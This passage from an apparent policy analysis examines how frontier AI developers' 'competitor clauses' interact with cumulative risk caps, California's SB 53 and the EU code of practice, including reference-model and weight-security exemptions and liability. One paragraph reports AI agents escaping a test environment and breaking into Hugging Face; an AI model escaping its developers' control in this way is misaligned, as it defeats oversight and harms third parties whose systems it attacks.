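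A cap on cumulative risk is more flexible. Suppose developers keep the 5-point limit for each release and add a limit of 10 points above the world without AI. The third release then passes, at 9 points in total, and the fourth fails, at 12. But developers now have a reason to compete for the remaining allowance, since only one point is left after the third release and the first to publish can take it. A company outside the scheme could use up the whole allowance at once.

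A regulator could divide such an allowance in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how US rocket-launch rules once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, such as explosive debris, and later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, roughly their sum. No authority can divide risk this way among AI developers worldwide. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends reducing total risk later, but this would be hard with open weights because most of the reduction would have to come from outside the models, for example from faster software repairs.

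OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents two developers from both invoking the clause by citing each other, because they cannot each have the stronger safeguards. The requirement does much less to prevent a race to the bottom, because a company can weaken its safeguards a long way and still be more protective than a careless rival.

The Frontier Model Forum has suggested a looser version, in which developers would keep their standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. Developers would only have to match the baseline, so two of them could again each cite the other as justification. The Forum also does not say whether the baseline is the best current practice, the average or the worst. The proposal would work rather like the French transport rule if the baseline were the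 best practice, but would add little to the existing clauses if it were the worst.

Public notice takes little effort and would make accumulation easier to see, especially if developers had to report both figures, such as the 3 and the 15 points for the fifth release. For open weights, the notice would have to come before the release, while there was still time to object. Even then, the developer would be judging its own release. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about Anthropic's policy, which says companies should present a "strong argument" that they have controlled certain risks. He asks who decides whether an argument is strong, and would not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own.

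The remaining proposal is a top risk tier in which the availability of other models could never justify release. In the example, developers might agree never to publish a model that gives novices more than a 12 per cent chance of success, even if a 14 per cent model is already available. Below that level, they could still take other models into account. This would fit the promise not to deploy a model "at all" better than any of the other proposals, and only for the most dangerous models would developers have to hold back while others release similar ones. It would work best with a baseline fixed at a stated date, so that the tier's threshold would not shift over time.

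Anthropic's policy already contains something similar for known chemical and biological weapons, where the company plans to keep its protections whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz thinks open-weight models presumably could not meet the standard Anthropic recommends for the whole industry at that level. Meta's framework has become less categorical, since the instruction at its critical level was once "Stop" and is now to develop with mitigations.

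A company would be most tempted to abandon its top tier when a rival had just crossed it, and the Seoul commitments allow this if the company publishes its reasons. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* encourages companies to experiment with their own limits, but describes regulators as the most legitimate actors to set them. A regulator could also keep a limit in place after a competitor had broken it, at least for companies under its jurisdiction.

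## How California law and the EU code treat comparisons with other models

No regulator has set a common limit on the risk from AI models, but California and the European Union have given some legal force to the limits developers set for themselves. In both places, a public authority can now check whether a developer follows its own limits, so it matters whether the law counts a rival's model as part of the baseline for measuring risk.

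### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September, created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenues exceed $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before or when they deploy a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the definition includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying".

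The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have evaded the control of its developer or user, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

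The Act does not count a risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Its definition of a foundation model has no minimum size, so it includes practically every general-purpose language model. A developer can disregard the risk of its model repeating steps for making a toxin if a textbook already contains them, but not if the only other source is another model, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The baseline for comparison is therefore close to today's world without AI, and a rival's release does not change it.

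Lawmakers added this exclusion late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists it among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The wording leaves at least one gap, because an ordinary website that posts a model's answer is arguably a source other than a foundation model. An open model's output could therefore enter the baseline indirectly.

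The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not apply to a model that breaks into networks by itself, even if hacking manuals already described the techniques. But the cyber category requires an attack without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helped a hacker who directed each step would fall outside that category.

The definition has a limited effect on companies' thresholds. Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft considers "currently available open-weights models" when it rates a model's danger, and the Act does not expressly forbid this. The attorney general could argue that such a framework leaves out risks that count under the Act. Microsoft could reply that a developer only has to describe how it approaches its thresholds. The committee's analysis supports that reply by stating that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

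Some powerful open models may fall outside the Act. By the estimate given earlier, Meta's Muse Spark Open would have needed about 400 trillion tokens of training to reach the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

### Using a competitor clause in California

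The Act does not prohibit competitor clauses. A developer that relies on one in its published framework is complying with the framework if it meets the clause's conditions. If it ignores a condition, it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose OpenAI relied on section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework to weaken its cyber safeguards after a rival's release. If it never publicly acknowledged the change, the breach would be easy to show. The condition about overall risk would be harder to enforce, because OpenAI promises only that "we assess" that the change would not meaningfully increase that risk. The state might have to prove that OpenAI made no genuine assessment, not merely that its assessment was wrong. OpenAI would also have to comply with its Frontier Governance Framework, which has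 no competitor clause.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 provision would be even harder to breach because, as Williams and colleagues quote it, the company calls its security levels "recommended" and says it may adjust them if its understanding of the risks changes.

A developer without a competitor clause could add one. The Act gives it 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. The literal wording might let a developer relax a rule, publish a model's weights the next week and explain the change afterwards. The attorney general could argue that the old framework was binding until the developer published the new one. The Act doesn't settle which view is right, and by the time a court did, the weights would have been public for months or years.

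Outsiders may learn of a breach from staff. The Act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. Such an employee might know that the company never tested the rival model it cited. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

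The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any developer subject to it. The legislature had cut the maximum from $10 million. The Act gives the state no power to block a release.

Nobody has yet tested a competitor clause in a California court. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control.

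In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The suit follows a July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Its caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not the Act, so the case may not show what complying with a framework requires, though it does show that the state can seek an injunction under older laws.

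### Accepting risk under the EU code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Muse Spark Open would reach that figure if it were trained on about 40 trillion tokens, which is close to what some developers have reported for other models.

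A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. According to the European Commission (2025), providers can rely on this chapter to meet their obligations. They may also use other methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Following the code does not conclusively prove that a provider has complied.

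The Commission's first list of the code's signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Others may have joined since. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it cannot simply rely on the code's exemptions.

A company that follows the chapter defines tiers of systemic risk by what a model can do. It must justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for attackers getting around its safeguards. It may proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them before proceeding and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This resembles the Seoul pledge, except that the company must give its reasoning to the AI Office,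 the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The chapter does not specify whether a company may call a risk acceptable because a rival's model already poses it. Williams and colleagues consider the safety implications unclear. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code.

Some of the wording favours comparison with other models. A company may gather information about the capabilities of other models on the market, and must take that information into account when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The chapter's description of weapons and cyber risks includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. If an open model has already lowered a barrier, a developer could argue that a second open model does not lower it further.

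The chapter probably does not allow a company to publish a dangerous model merely because another is available. It contains an explicit exemption for weight security when a more capable open model exists, but none for safeguards against misuse. Those safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model, and a rival's release does not make them more robust. Only the Commission or a court can settle the question.

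Rival models could also affect whether the duties apply at all. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with it, urged the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and expected hundreds of models to pass the computing threshold soon. Under their approach, the duties would still apply to a model that matched the most advanced ones, but could stop applying to one that fell well behind, even if it was no less dangerous than before.

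### Comparison with a safe model

The chapter reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer may choose a rival's model as the reference, but only if it meets strict conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter was published, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its risks were found acceptable and the AI Office has received the report.
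- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

GLM-5.3 came out after the chapter, so it would need the full assessment. Even if it had one, it could be rejected because testers easily got past its safeguards. Downloading the weights also might not give a developer enough information about the model.

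The new model must then score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Minor improvements are allowed if they do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different route to harm, or know of any difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

These small allowances could add up if each new model became the reference for the next. The chapter seems to prevent this. A model released after the chapter can serve as a reference only if it completed the full assessment, which excludes models that skipped parts of it as "similarly safe".

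The developer of a model that qualifies does not have to commission an independent external evaluation before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. It can also skip the public summary and the six-monthly update to its report. It still has to show that the model's risks are acceptable and provide adequate safeguards. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Six months is reasonable for a hosted model, but a developer that had published the weights could not withdraw them if it then discovered a danger.

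### Weight security

Commitment 6 of the chapter exempts a company from the requirements for protecting a model's weights if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption applies even if the downloadable model is unsafe and its developer did not follow the code.

In the invented example, a model that gives novices an 11 per cent chance of success would be exempt if an open model gave them 14 per cent. It would not be exempt if the open model also gave them 11 per cent, because the exemption covers only inferior models. Google DeepMind's provision of September 2025 is looser, since it applies to models whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different".

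The chapter does not specify which capabilities to compare. A model might be worse than GLM-5.3 at hacking but better at biology, and a thief interested in biology would have good reason to steal it. Companies are supposed to interpret the code's measures in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, so a company should probably claim the exemption only if its model is inferior in every dangerous area.

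The exemption lets the developer stop protecting the 11 per cent model's weights from theft to the chapter's standard, but the developer must still find the risks of open release acceptable before offering the weights for download. The chapter therefore settles how a comparison with an open model affects the security requirements, but not how it affects the safety assessment.

### Enforcement in Europe

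The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, far above California's penalty for a single violation.

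The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could end a company's own distribution of open weights but could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

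The Commission has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. The chapter's chairs had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. By early December, no decision was publicly known on whether a company may rely on a comparison with a rival's model when it judges a risk acceptable.

### Liability when another model would have done the same harm

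A company that satisfies regulators may still face claims for damages, and California's Act leaves duties under other laws in place. If an attacker used a company's open model to cause harm, the company's obvious defence would be that the attacker could have used a rival's. This defence relies on the law's usual "but-for" test of whether the harm would have happened anyway.

Some courts set that test aside when several parties contributed to a harm and would otherwise all escape liability. Williams and colleagues give the example of the five asbestos mines. For AI, they have in mind cases where several models contribute to one person's injury, for instance through sexual images made without consent.

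The comparison is closest when an attacker uses several models. All five mines exposed the worker to asbestos, but an attacker may use only one open model. In that case, the developers of the other models contributed nothing to the harm. The developer of the model that was used can argue only from what the attacker might have done instead, which is arguably a weaker excuse than the mines had.

Proof would also be difficult, because a model running on an attacker's own computer may leave no record that a claimant can obtain, whereas employment records can show where someone worked. A claimant might also have to show that the developer owed a duty of care and that the attacker's crime did not break the chain of responsibility. Williams and colleagues claim only that the danger of liability appears real "in principle" and that courts in some jurisdictions would reason this way, and they cite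 no decision about an AI model.

A competitor clause could help an injured person prove one part of a claim, that the developer had foreseen the harm. To use section 4.3 properly, OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards against a severe risk it had already identified. The announcement would help OpenAI show California that it had followed its framework, but the injured person could use it as evidence of foresight.
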